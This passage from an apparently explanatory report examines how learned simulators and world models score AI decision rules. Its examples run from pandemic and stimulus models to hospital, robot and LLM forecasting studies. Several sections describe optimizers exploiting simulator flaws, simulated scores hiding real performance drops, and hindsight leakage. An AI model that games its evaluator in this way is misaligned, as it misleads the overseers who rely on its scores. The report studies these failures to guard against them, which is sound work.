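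The Imperial model is less circular. Knock and colleagues fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions and antibody tests recorded after the decision, so a smaller or slower epidemic would have lowered the estimate of lives lost. It is still not an independent review, because one of its authors was an advisor whose team had modelled lockdowns for the government in March 2020.

### A check that could have failed

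Testing the stimulus required evidence that could have counted against it, and economists found some in the way the law divided money between states. The law raised the federal share of every state's costs for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by at least 6.2 percentage points. A state that spent $10 billion a year on Medicaid therefore gained at least $620 million, and one that spent $2 billion gained at least $124 million. The size of a state's programme mostly reflected choices made before the recession. If the money had no effect on employment, states that received more per resident because of those earlier choices should have had no better employment than the others.

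Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and three colleagues made this comparison in *Does State Fiscal Relief during Recessions Increase Employment?* (2012). They estimated that each additional $100,000 produced 3.8 job-years (a job-year is one job lasting one year). Daniel Wilson looked at a wider range of the spending and found a smaller effect of about eight jobs per million dollars in the first year, though the two measures are not directly comparable because job-years add up over time. Timothy Conley and Bill Dupor found gains in state and local government jobs but could not establish any gain in private employment. In a 2019 survey of such studies, Chodorow-Reich preferred a multiplier of 1.8, which is within the CBO's range for federal purchases.

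These results support the advisors' claim that the spending would raise employment, with evidence that the CBO had not built into its forecast. They are less informative about the total number of jobs, because a comparison between states cancels out anything that affects all of them equally. The Federal Reserve does not raise interest rates in response to one state receiving more money, and that state's residents do not have to repay the extra federal debt alone. Both facts can make the effect estimated by comparing states larger than the effect of the same spending nationwide. The national effect could also be larger, because people in a state that receives money spend part of it on goods from other states.

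## When the judge is a learned simulator: theory and controlled tests

Economists and epidemiologists wrote the models behind the CBO's and the Inquiry's figures, and outsiders could dispute the equations. Someone scoring an AI advisor on thousands of decisions may prefer a learned simulator, because no expert has to write equations for it and each extra scenario takes almost no extra work. Several recent papers work out how errors in such a simulator affect the scores, and test the theory in settings where the researchers could look up the right answer.

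### How a simulator scores a decision rule

Suppose a hospital trains a simulator on hourly records of its patients' readings and treatments. The simulator predicts the next hour's readings and a reward, which is a number for how well the patient is doing. To score a decision rule, the analyst starts from a recorded patient and applies the rule to choose a treatment. The simulator predicts the next readings, the analyst applies the rule to those, and so on until the run ends. The analyst adds up the rewards, repeats this for many patients and averages the totals.

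After the first hour, every prediction starts from an earlier prediction, so errors can accumulate. Their effect also depends on how far ahead the analyst looks. The analyst sets this with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a rule that earns a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100, a figure called the effective horizon.

### From one-step errors to errors in value

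The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, connects a simulator's one-step errors to its errors about a rule's total value. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, give an exact version:

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = E[b] / (1 − γ)

b = (r − r̂) + γ(v − v̂)

Here π is the decision rule, J is its true value and Ĵ is its simulated value. The one-step error b has two parts, and the first, r − r̂, is the error in the immediate reward. In the second, v is the average value of the next situation when reality produces it, and v̂ is the average when the simulator does. Both values are calculated inside the simulator. A wrong next situation therefore counts only as far as it changes later rewards. E[b] is the average of b over the situations the rule reaches in reality, with later ones weighted less.

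With a discount factor of 0.99, an average one-step error of 0.01 becomes an error of 1 in value. That hardly matters if one rule is worth 50 and another 90, but it could reverse the ranking of two rules that differ by half a point.

Nobody can calculate E[b] from old records for a rule that nobody has used, because it depends on where the rule would lead. Theorists therefore work with the largest possible one-step error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original bound for rewards between 0 and 1. In slightly simplified notation it is

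error in value ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest error in the reward and δ is the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next situations. They show that this bound is far too loose for long horizons, and replace it with

error in value ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table compares the two for γ = 0.99 and no error in rewards, so that the highest possible value is 100.

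| Probability misplaced at each step | Original bound | Tight bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 2% | 198 | 66.4 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The original bound soon exceeds 100 because it counts the same misplaced probability again at every step. The second bound can't be improved, because some simulators have errors as large as it allows. For example, suppose a real patient stays well forever and earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. The simulator gives the patient a 1% chance at each step of permanently entering a state that earns nothing. After 100 steps, only 37% of the simulated patients are still well, and the simulated value is about 50.

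Most simulators will do better than their worst case, and some errors do no harm. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simulator can get every next state wrong and still give the exact value of every rule, as when a driving simulator shows every passing car in the wrong colour. It also proves that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions. Prediction accuracy alone therefore cannot establish whether a simulator ranks two particular actions correctly, and the analyst has to compare the error with the difference in value between them.

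### Why a ranking can survive bad levels

Running both options through the same model removes any error that they share, as in the worked example of an advisor's credit. Ariq and Ahmad make this precise by subtracting the lemma for one rule, μ, from the lemma for another, π:

[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = (E[b for π] − E[b for μ]) / (1 − γ)

The error in a simulator's estimate of the difference between two rules depends only on the difference between their average one-step errors. If a simulator understates the reward by 0.2 at every step, its estimate of every rule's value is 20 points too low at γ = 0.99, but the estimated differences between rules are still correct.

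Errors cancel less well when the rules lead to different situations. Suppose a hospital simulator overstates the reward by 0.02 for every hour in intensive care and is otherwise perfect. Over 100 hours, patients under one rule spend 30% of their time there, and patients under another spend 10%. The simulator overstates the total reward by 0.6 for the first rule and 0.2 for the second, so it will rank the first higher even if the second is better by 0.3.

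Ariq and Ahmad tested this on two standard simulated-robot tasks, a running cheetah and a walking two-legged figure. A physics program stood in for reality, so the right answer was easy to find. For each task, they trained decision rules with three algorithms, three times each, and saved every run at five stages, giving 45 rules per task. They fitted a learned simulator to 500,000 recorded steps, then scored each rule with 128 runs in the learned simulator and 50 in the physics program.

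The simulated and real rankings agreed well. Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 (every pair in opposite order) to 1 (every pair in the same order), was 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking. The simulator therefore misordered about 2% of the 990 pairs for running and 10% for walking. Its predicted scores were less accurate for walking, where the best rule earned 171 in reality but no rule scored above 136.5 in the simulator.

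For rules from the same training run, most of the error cancelled on the walking task, where the error in the difference was 11% of the two rules' combined errors, compared with 67% on the running task. On the walking task, the simulator ranked 4.4% of same-run pairs in the wrong order, but 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random starting points. This is discouraging for anyone using a simulator to judge an advisor, because an AI system's recommendation and a minister's own choice usually have even less in common than two training runs of one algorithm. But on the running task, errors cancelled slightly better between unrelated rules, so similarity does not reliably predict how much of the error will cancel.

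Ariq and Ahmad then asked how many real runs it would take to confirm that one rule beat another. Their procedure corrects the simulated difference by the average error found in real runs, and declares a winner only if the remaining uncertainty is small enough. The uncertainty ranges were correct more than 99% of the time, but they were so wide that the procedure could rarely declare a winner. With 64 real runs, the largest number tested, it did so for 13.2% of decisions on the running task and none on the walking task. Starting both rules from the same position did not help, because their paths soon separated and their errors became almost unrelated. On the walking task with 64 runs, a method that used only real runs chose better rules.

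### Training a rule inside the simulator

A harder test is to let an algorithm use the simulator's scores to improve a rule. Ariq and Ahmad took ten rules for each task and trained them for 500 more steps inside a fixed simulator. The rules' real scores fell by an average of 22.4 points for running and 28.5 for walking, while their simulated scores fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. One running rule fell from 328.8 to 150.0 in reality, while its simulated score rose from 371.6 to 372.9. Two or four real checks detected no such reversals. Eight checks detected two-thirds of them on the running task and none on the walking task.

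Here, simulated scores fell on average along with real performance. This differs from the usual account of model exploitation, in which a rule finds a flaw in the simulator and its simulated score rises while its real performance drops. But an institution that watched only the simulated scores would still have missed most of the drop in real performance.

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that a simulator can rank fixed rules from the claim that it can be used to optimize rules. Closed-loop runs can support the first claim if their rankings agree with real-world rankings. Supporting the second also requires testing whether an optimizer can exploit the simulator.

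Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a simulator exploitable if one rule does better than another in reality but worse in the simulator. They prove that exploitability is nearly unavoidable when the set of possible rules is large enough to contain some rule together with every small adjustment of it. A simulator must then rank all the rules in the set exactly as they rank in reality, give them all the same value, or reverse at least one pair.

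Suppose a treatment rule has two adjustable settings, such as how readily it gives fluids and how readily it gives a drug. At any combination of settings, the direction of change that improves the real outcome fastest may differ from the one that improves the simulated outcome fastest. If it does, some small change improves the real outcome but worsens the simulated one, so the rules before and after that change are a reversed pair. If the two directions agree at every combination, the rules have the same order under both outcomes. Limiting the search to nearly optimal rules does not prevent reversals, because small changes are still possible within that set.

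The theorem applies to finite sets of states and actions, and guarantees only that a reversed pair exists. The two rules in that pair may differ by a trivial amount, and no one may ever need to choose between them. The theorem also does not cover short lists of rules. For some short lists, every possible simulator gives the right order, for instance when one rule always earns the reward, another never does and a third sometimes does. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition that makes a short list safe. The theorem is thus more worrying when training an advisor by searching inside a simulator than when comparing two options people had already written down.

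Since small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker fault. A simulator is ε-exploitable if reality favours one rule by more than ε and the simulator favours the other by more than ε. (Here ε is a difference in value, not an error in reward.) Using the tight bound of Lobel and Parr, they prove that this cannot happen when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

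H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the simulator misplaces up to 1% of the probability at each step and the analyst can accept reversals of up to 1 point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10. Over 100 steps, the same guarantee would require the simulator to misplace no more than about 0.01% of the probability at each step. The guarantee depends on the simulator's largest error for any action in any situation, and records contain no evidence about the error for an action in situations where nobody has tried it.

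### The optimizer's curse

Picking the option with the highest simulated score favours options whose scores are too high, even when no policy was trained inside the simulator. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose again that the decision maker's chosen option yielded 100, and that an advisor uses a model with a standard error of 10 to search 100 alternatives. Each alternative is also worth exactly 100, and the model's errors are independent, normal and unbiased. The highest score will average about 125, so the advisor would get credit for an improvement of 25 by recommending an alternative that is no better than the chosen option.

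Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that if errors average zero and have a typical size σ, with no unusually fat tails, the winner among N options is overrated on average by at most

2σ√(ln N)

The formula gives an upper limit of about 4.3σ for N = 100 and about 6.1σ for N = 10,000. The average in the example was lower, about 2.5σ. The curse grows slowly, but they also prove that in some cases it does grow with √(ln N), so no better general formula would remove that growth. In Ariq and Ahmad's walking task, the normalized regret from choosing the rule the simulator ranked first rose from 0.047 to 0.083 when the list grew from 8 rules to 32. On the running task, where the simulator ranked the rules almost perfectly, regret fell.

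High accuracy does not protect against this. Ma and Zhao consider a list in which half the options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The model scores every option correctly except one worthless option, which it scores slightly above 1. If there are 1,000 options and that score is 1.1, the model's R², a measure of how much of the variation its predictions explain, is above 0.995. Yet choosing the option with the highest score yields a worthless one. A model that exaggerates every value but keeps the order can also have a terrible R² and always pick the best option.

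### Proposing, certifying and auditing

Under Ma and Zhao's remedy, an institution may freely use a model's predictions to decide what to try next and to train other models. But it may use only real outcomes to certify conclusions, which means ruling options out, declaring a winner or reporting the winner's value. They prove that if the institution keeps to this rule and uses valid confidence intervals, a bad model can waste real trials but cannot make the certified conclusions less reliable.

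In their example of what happens otherwise, two options are worth 0 and 1, and a model predicts these values in reverse. A careless procedure records the model's predictions as if they were measurements. Each round adds another identical prediction, so the apparent uncertainty shrinks, and the procedure soon selects the worthless option without a single real trial. The CBO's reviews of the stimulus had a milder form of this problem.

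Zhu and colleagues propose a related rule for AI agents, under which an agent acts on a simulator's suggestion only if the predicted advantage is larger than a bound on the simulator's error. They tested it on three benchmarks in which a language model has to call software tools correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, succeeded on 63% of tasks alone. Its success rate fell to 51% when it always followed the simulator and rose to 92% with the rule. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 74%, 51% and 92%.

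Auditing a model's predictions on a random sample of options can miss the errors that affect its choices. Suppose the model badly overrates 1% of options. If it picks the option with the highest predicted score from 100 random options, the chance that the pick is overrated can be as high as 63%, because a single overrated option can get the top score. Ma and Zhao recommend an audit that imitates how the model will be used. The auditor repeatedly draws a list of options, lets the model pick one and checks only the picks. About 300 such checks without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of picks fail. A random audit would need roughly 100 times as many checks to support the same conclusion for lists of 100.

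The tests used three tasks for which the real outcome of every option was known. One task had 1,152 configurations of a machine-learning method, another had 576 configurations of a second method, and the third had 15,625 neural network designs. The tests involved fitting 432 predictive models in all.

The clearest result came from two fits of the same linear method to the same task. One overrated 24.7% of the options by more than the tolerance and the other 25.2%, so auditing random options could not have distinguished them. Checking their picks did, because when each fit was used to choose the best of 1,000 options, the first fit's choice was never overrated by that much and the second's always was.

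Across all the fits, Ma and Zhao compared how well R² and an audit statistic track the regret from using the model. The audit statistic is the rate at which a fresh random option beats the model's pick by more than the tolerance. Its rank correlation with regret was 0.89 to 0.99, or 0.80 to 0.94 with only 120 rounds of checks, while the correlation for R² was as low as 0.33. They also trained a model on only the worse half of the options and accepted its choice without checking. The model predicted a score of 0.43 for that choice, but the actual score was 0.34.

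Using models that had been checked greatly reduced the number of real tests needed. On the neural network task, a model screened 100 designs at a time and only its pick was tested. This found a design in the top 1% with 25 times fewer real tests than random search. For a campaign to find 100 designs, the reduction was 14-fold after including the tests needed to train and audit the model. A more efficient search without a model might have narrowed the gap.

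These experiments involve single choices, where one test reveals an option's value. Ma and Zhao show that their results extend to choosing among a fixed list of decision rules, where a test is one complete real run of a rule. They do not resolve how to certify each step as a learning system improves a rule.

Single historic decisions are harder to audit. A hospital can test the treatment a simulator ranks best on future patients, if doctors agree that it is safe, but nobody can rerun September 2020 with a circuit-breaker. By Ma and Zhao's rule, a simulator's estimate of what a circuit-breaker would have done remains a proposal, however well the simulator has performed on other cases.

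### What is lost without a structural model

A structural model can fail in all the ways described earlier, but replacing it with a learned simulator loses five things that help people judge an advisor.

Critics can dispute a structural model's assumptions one by one. In the ferry example, they could ask whether good weather made the ferry more attractive in the months when it cost more. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains the difference between structural models and machine learning as a choice of which prediction rules to search. An economist starts with a small set in which every rule has a meaning. For example, one model of how people value lotteries has a single unknown, their aversion to risk. A machine-learning method searches an enormous set for the rule that fits best. The resulting network also rests on assumptions,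 but a critic cannot find the weight that represents people's response to price and argue that it is too high.

The simulator may also not be independent of the AI advisor it judges. If both learned from the same records, both can make the same mistake, as the new treatment rule and the trained model did in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis experiment. If the advisor plans with the simulator, it is also hard to tell how much of the advisor's loss comes from the simulator. Zhu and colleagues divide this loss into the part that would remain with a perfect simulator and the part due to the simulator's errors, and prove that records of the advisor's ordinary work cannot separate the two, however long they are. The missing information can be entirely about actions the advisor never tried, so the simulator may even have been right about every action the advisor took.

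A third loss concerns predictions about rarely tried actions. The ferry equation gives an answer for a fare that nobody has charged, while a network relies only on patterns in its training data. Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, trained models on some datasets of risky choices and tested them on others. Economic models transferred more reliably than two popular black-box algorithms. According to Liang, the black boxes predicted better within a single dataset, and the economic models predicted better precisely when the new data involved different lotteries. Predicting the outcome of an untaken branch is often like predicting choices between different lotteries.

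Learned simulators also tend to be easier for an optimizer to exploit. A model with two parameters can be wrong in only a few ways, and its errors usually change gradually from one option to the next. A flexible network can be badly wrong in a small part of its range while being accurate everywhere else. Such an error barely affects an average score, but an algorithm that searches thousands of rules may well find it.

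Finally, trust in a simulator does not carry over when developers retrain it. Ma and Zhao's two linear fits were made the same way but behaved in opposite ways, so an audit applies only to the version tested. They treat an audit as void after retraining or a change in the kind of options under consideration, partly as a precaution. In one test they gradually shifted the options towards worse designs, and old audits became unreliable only after a fairly large shift. Renewing an audit took 120 real tests, and all the renewed audits held. A cabinet that makes one such decision in a decade could not run that many tests, though a laboratory easily could.

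### Hindsight leakage

Simulators used to judge past decisions have a further problem if their training data include what happened next. A language model trained on text about the winter of 2020 cannot easily simulate what a forecaster would have expected in September. Researchers call this hindsight or temporal leakage.

Leakage makes a simulator look more accurate than it is. The simulator can reproduce from memory the outcome of the policy that was chosen, but its data contain no outcome for the policy that wasn't. A good match with history then doesn't support the counterfactual estimate. Leakage can also make an advisor look foolish for not knowing something that only became clear later.

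Even a little leakage can greatly reduce a forecast's measured error. If a forecast made without leakage gives a probability of 0.6 to an event that then happens, its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. If a trace of the outcome in the training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the squared error falls to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes w(2 − w) of the error, so moving it halfway removes three-quarters.

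The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled after that date, so leakage was impossible. Four of the five did significantly better on the older of these questions, because models have more information about the period just before their data end. They prove that scores alone cannot separate leakage from this legitimate advantage. An auditor also needs other evidence, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff date or a comparable model whose data end earlier. With these methods, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious.

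Leakage may be more common when a model has to make decisions about a dated situation. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 language models monthly economic data and asked for market predictions, sometimes with the date and sometimes without. In all six 2026-generation models tested, adding the date made predictions for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm months. When Jia put a false date on the data, the pessimism tended to follow the false date. The three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect showed no clear sign of it.

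Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Jia cites a study in which such instructions left a 52% performance gap between pretended and genuine ignorance. Training a model to use only evidence from before a given date works better. The method in *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which rewards a model for doing this, cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. A simulator whose data end before the decision is safer still. Developers' stated cutoff dates are only a rough guide, since in Jia's tests some models' usable knowledge ended as much as eight months earlier.

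### Faults that theory does not remove

Defenders of learned simulators can reply that theory-based models share several of these faults. The theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues covers any imperfect model, including a theory-based one, and they note that robot controllers have long exploited errors in handwritten physics simulators. The optimizer's curse also applies to an epidemic model used to choose among 50,000 lockdown schedules, though it is weaker there because the model's errors will be similar for similar schedules. Both kinds of model also need policy invariance.

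Theory-based models are not always independent of the advisor either, as Ferguson's role in the Imperial model shows, or blind to the outcome, as the early publication of PROGRESA results shows. Re-estimating a structural model can also overturn its conclusions, as happened with the Imperial team's estimate for care home visits.

A model based on a theory may still rule out very little. Liang describes a measure of restrictiveness that is 0 if a model can fit any pattern and 1 if it fits random patterns no better than a very simple benchmark. A popular version of prospect theory, a leading account of how people weigh risks, scores only 0.28 for simple lotteries, so its good fit to data on those lotteries is weak evidence that the theory is right. Gechter and colleagues suspect that one of their two structural models did badly in Morocco because part of it was too flexible.

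Learned models also often predict better where data are plentiful. Liang reports that a leading economic model of how people learn in repeated games improved on a naive guess only about 30% as much as machine learning did.

These replies are strongest on independence and optimization, which depend largely on how people use a model. They are weaker on untried actions, where the evidence from lotteries favours theory, and on open assumptions, since readers could at least trace the Imperial team's changed result to a revised model. Some researchers combine the two approaches. In one study that Liang describes, economic theory specified how people combine a lottery's prizes and probabilities, while a neural network learned how much they value each prize and how they distort each probability. The combined model predicted choices better than the standard version of the theory, and critics could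 still dispute its main assumption.

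## Learned simulators checked against robots, people and patients

Robotics is the easiest field in which to check a learned simulator, because researchers can go back and test the policy they did not choose the first time. They return the objects to their starting positions, load a different decision rule and run the trial again. The decision rule is usually a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and the learned simulator is a video generator. The simulator takes an image of the scene and the robot's movements and produces the next frames, which the rule uses to compute the next movements. A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. The rule's score is the share of runs that succeed.

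Some teams compare these scores with results from a real robot. Others use a physics simulator, a program in which engineers hand-code the laws of motion, because it gives exact answers with little effort. Agreement with a physics simulator is weaker evidence because its scenes are simpler and more uniform than a real table, and its physics is also a model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar rules

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, compared an early version of the simulator they later named WorldGym with LIBERO, a physics simulator of table-top tasks. They started with OpenVLA, an open robot model whose runs had supplied part of the simulator's training data, and made three worse versions of it by adding random noise to its movements. The first row below averages its results over LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

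| Decision rule | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| OpenVLA with a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The learned simulator ranked the three noisy rules correctly, and for the original rule it ordered the four sets of tasks correctly by difficulty. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it preserves rankings. But it scored the original rule about 24 points too low and the slightly noisy one 41 points too high, so it ranked a rule that almost always fails above the original. The slightly noisy rule's score has a standard error of 15 points, so chance could explain which of the two came out ahead, but it is unlikely to explain why a true gap of almost 60 points disappeared.

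An institution's records also mostly describe its usual practice, so a simulator with this bias would underrate that practice and overrate an advisor's unfamiliar recommendation.

In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues compared a later version with real robots and report that simulated success rates correlate highly with real ones. PaperNotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of that study, gives figures for three rules on 17 tasks, with ten trials per task. OpenVLA succeeded in 70.6% of real trials and 67.4% of simulated ones, Octo in 20.0% and 23.8%, and RT-1-X in 18.5% and 15.5%. All three estimates are within four points of the real rates and rank the rules in the same order. However, the real trials don't establish whether Octo is better than RT-1-X, because with 170 trials per rule, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4 points.

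The same summary gives a correlation of 0.78 between simulated and real success, task by task. This correlation depends on which results the researchers pool. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) runs the same three rules in five simulators and calculates the correlation both within each rule and over all 51 combinations of rule and task. The pooled correlation can be high because one rule is much better than the other two.

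### Close agreement with physics simulators

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) report much smaller errors against LIBERO. They ran eight rules from the same 300 starting positions in both simulators. The rules' true success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%, and PrimeSim ranked all eight correctly. The correlation was 0.99, the average error was 2.8 percentage points and the largest was 7.0.

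The simulator they compared it with had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best rules. Their true success rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, but it estimated about 67%, 69% and 67%, placing the best rule slightly below the other two. Davies and colleagues point out that accuracy matters most among the strong rules, because people use such simulators to choose which version of a rule to keep.

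*DriftWorld* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a learned simulator to score seven rules for pushing a T-shaped block into place and nine for tasks called Lift and Can. The correlations between these scores and the true scores were 0.98 for pushing, with one pair of rules in the wrong order, and 0.996 and 0.96 for Lift and Can. All the true scores came from physics simulators, although the introduction describes the learned simulator as ranking "real-world policies".

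### Why weak rules look good

Most recordings of robots show them succeeding, so a video generator trained on these recordings has many examples of a gripper closing on a cup and lifting it, but few of a gripper missing. When a simulated gripper narrowly misses, the generator may still show the cup rising. The rule being tested then continues as if the grasp had worked, and is scored as completing the task.

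*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of three robot models in several learned simulators and in the LIBERO benchmark. Two of the learned simulators systematically overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions of one model, which made the gaps between good and bad versions look smaller. One version of another model turned on a stove in 42% of its LIBERO trials, but the two simulators estimated 58% and 54%.

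Their remedy adds recorded failures to the training data and trains a second network to compare whole generated runs with recordings of what followed the same movements. The corrected simulator's estimate for the stove was 50%, which is closer but still too high. Its correlation with LIBERO rose from 0.82 to 0.96 for one robot model and from 0.53 to 0.91 for another.

Liu and colleagues also kept one control rule fixed and moved the bowl that the robot had to pick up. Positions count as familiar if they were within the range covered by the learned simulator's training data, and as new otherwise. Each figure comes from 25 runs.

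| Task and bowl position | Success in LIBERO | Estimate before correction | Estimate after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, new | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, new | 68% | 88% | 76% |

The uncorrected simulator's average error rose from 12 points at familiar positions to 28 at new ones, while the corrected simulator's stayed at 6. An audit only at familiar positions would have made the uncorrected simulator look usable and missed its worst error, predicting a 36% success rate for a rule that failed every time.

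Failures also helped in a test on real robots. *ProWorld* (2026) compares simulated with real success for 12 combinations of rule and task and fits a straight line to the results. Without failures in the training data, the line is

simulated success = 0.76 × real success + 18.4

and with failures it is

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

The first line gives a score of 26% to a rule that succeeds 10% of the time in reality, and 87% to one that succeeds 90% of the time. The second line gives 19% and 84%. Both lines therefore overstate the success of weak rules and slightly understate that of strong ones. An advisor whose proposal raised real success by 80 points would get credit for 61 or 66.

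Squeezing preserves the ranking of rules that are all run in the simulator, but it can reverse a comparison between a simulated proposal and a real record. Suppose that in reality the current practice succeeds 20% of the time and the proposal would succeed 10% of the time. The first line gives the proposal a simulated success rate of 26%, so it would wrongly appear better than the current practice.

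### Evidence from real robots

The largest check against real robots covered here is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). The team adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The main test covered eight versions of the rule controlling the robot, five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the generated videos. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates, the opposite of the error Liu and colleagues found.

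The team measured ranking with a score that weights each mistake by its size. For each rule, they took the largest real difference in success rate between it and any rule the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averaged these differences over all the rules. If the simulator's only mistake among eight rules was to swap two with real success rates of 60% and 64%, the score would be (0.04 + 0.04)/8, or 0.01. Swapping rules with rates of 20% and 80% would raise the score far more. The score reflects what a decision maker cares about better than a correlation does, because choosing the slightly worse of two similar rules does little harm.

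The Gemini Robotics Team also changed the scenes by adding coloured cloths to the background, soft toys, or objects the rules had not been trained on. For the strongest rule, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would affect success least, backgrounds more and new objects most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success. Rules were harder to compare on new objects because they all did badly, so there was little difference to detect.

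In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), six rules each ran in the same 90 real sessions. The correlation was 0.983 and the ranking score 0.002, but this test was easier in one respect because the simulator received the sequence of movements each rule had made, so the rule did not have to react to generated frames. Those movements can reveal what happened. For example, a robot that goes back for a second grasp has probably missed the first, and a simulator can use that clue. No such sequence exists for an option that nobody took, so the evaluator has to run the rule inside the simulator.

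*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between its scores for eight rules and a public leaderboard of real-robot results. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.88, based on 20 real trials per rule, and describes how invented successes distort estimates in competing simulators. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both simulators tested made the tasks look easier than they were, though this finding rests on only five real runs per task for each of three rules.

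| Study | Rules compared | Checked against | Correlation | Direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quevedo and colleagues, early version | 4 | Physics simulator | – | Underrates the familiar rule, overrates noisy ones |
| Quevedo and colleagues, later version | 3 | Real robots | 0.78, by task | Mixed |
| Davies and colleagues | 8 | Physics simulator | 0.99 | Small |
| Lu and colleagues | 7 and 9 | Physics simulators | 0.96 to 0.996 | One pair misordered in pushing |
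| Liu and colleagues, after correction | Versions of two models | Physics simulator | 0.91 and 0.96 | Still somewhat flattering in the examples above |
| *ProWorld* | 12 rule–task pairs | Real robots | 0.95 | Overrates weak rules |
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 | Real robot | Strong | Underrates |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Real robots | 0.98 | Small ranking errors |

Some learned simulators overestimate how well a policy performs and others underestimate it, so researchers can't correct a new simulator by assuming it is optimistic. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares seven simulators over more than 324,000 runs and finds that how reliably a simulator evaluates policies depends on its training data, how it represents movements, its memory and the choice of score.

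### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation depends on how different the rules are as well as on how accurate the simulator is. If the simulator's errors are independent of the rules' true success rates, the correlation is

s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true success rates and e is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. Among rules whose true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.97. Among close competitors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same simulator's correlation is 0.51.

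Researchers often test a simulator on rules of clearly different quality, as Davies and colleagues did, which is a sensible way to check whether it works at all. Decision makers more often argue over options that both look reasonable. To judge whether a simulator is accurate enough to decide between them, they need the size of its errors in points, which only some of these studies report.

Real trials also have sampling error. If a rule succeeds half the time, its measured success rate after 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would not match the results exactly. A moderate correlation in a small real-robot study may therefore reflect the number of trials more than the quality of the simulator.

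The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that agreement depends on which rules the researchers test. A simulator tuned on familiar versions of a rule may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video. Most of the rules in these studies are versions of a few published robot models, and few were trained in the simulator used to evaluate them.

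### Rules that improve inside a simulator

Ariq and Ahmad found that further training inside a fixed simulator made rules worse in reality, but several robot studies found the opposite. Davies and colleagues, for example, trained a rule for 200 steps entirely inside PrimeSim. Its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimate rose by almost the same amount, from 60.1% to 71.9%.

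Liu and colleagues tested their trained rules on a real two-armed robot, with 200 trials for each rule over four tasks. The starting rule succeeded in 31% of trials. Training in the uncorrected simulator raised this to 39%, an increase that could be due to chance. Training in the corrected one raised it to 51%, which chance is very unlikely to explain. Without retraining anything, Lu and colleagues had the rule generate 50 short sequences of movements at each step, ran them all in DriftWorld and carried out the one with the best predicted result. The block's average overlap with its target rose from 0.635 to 0.772.

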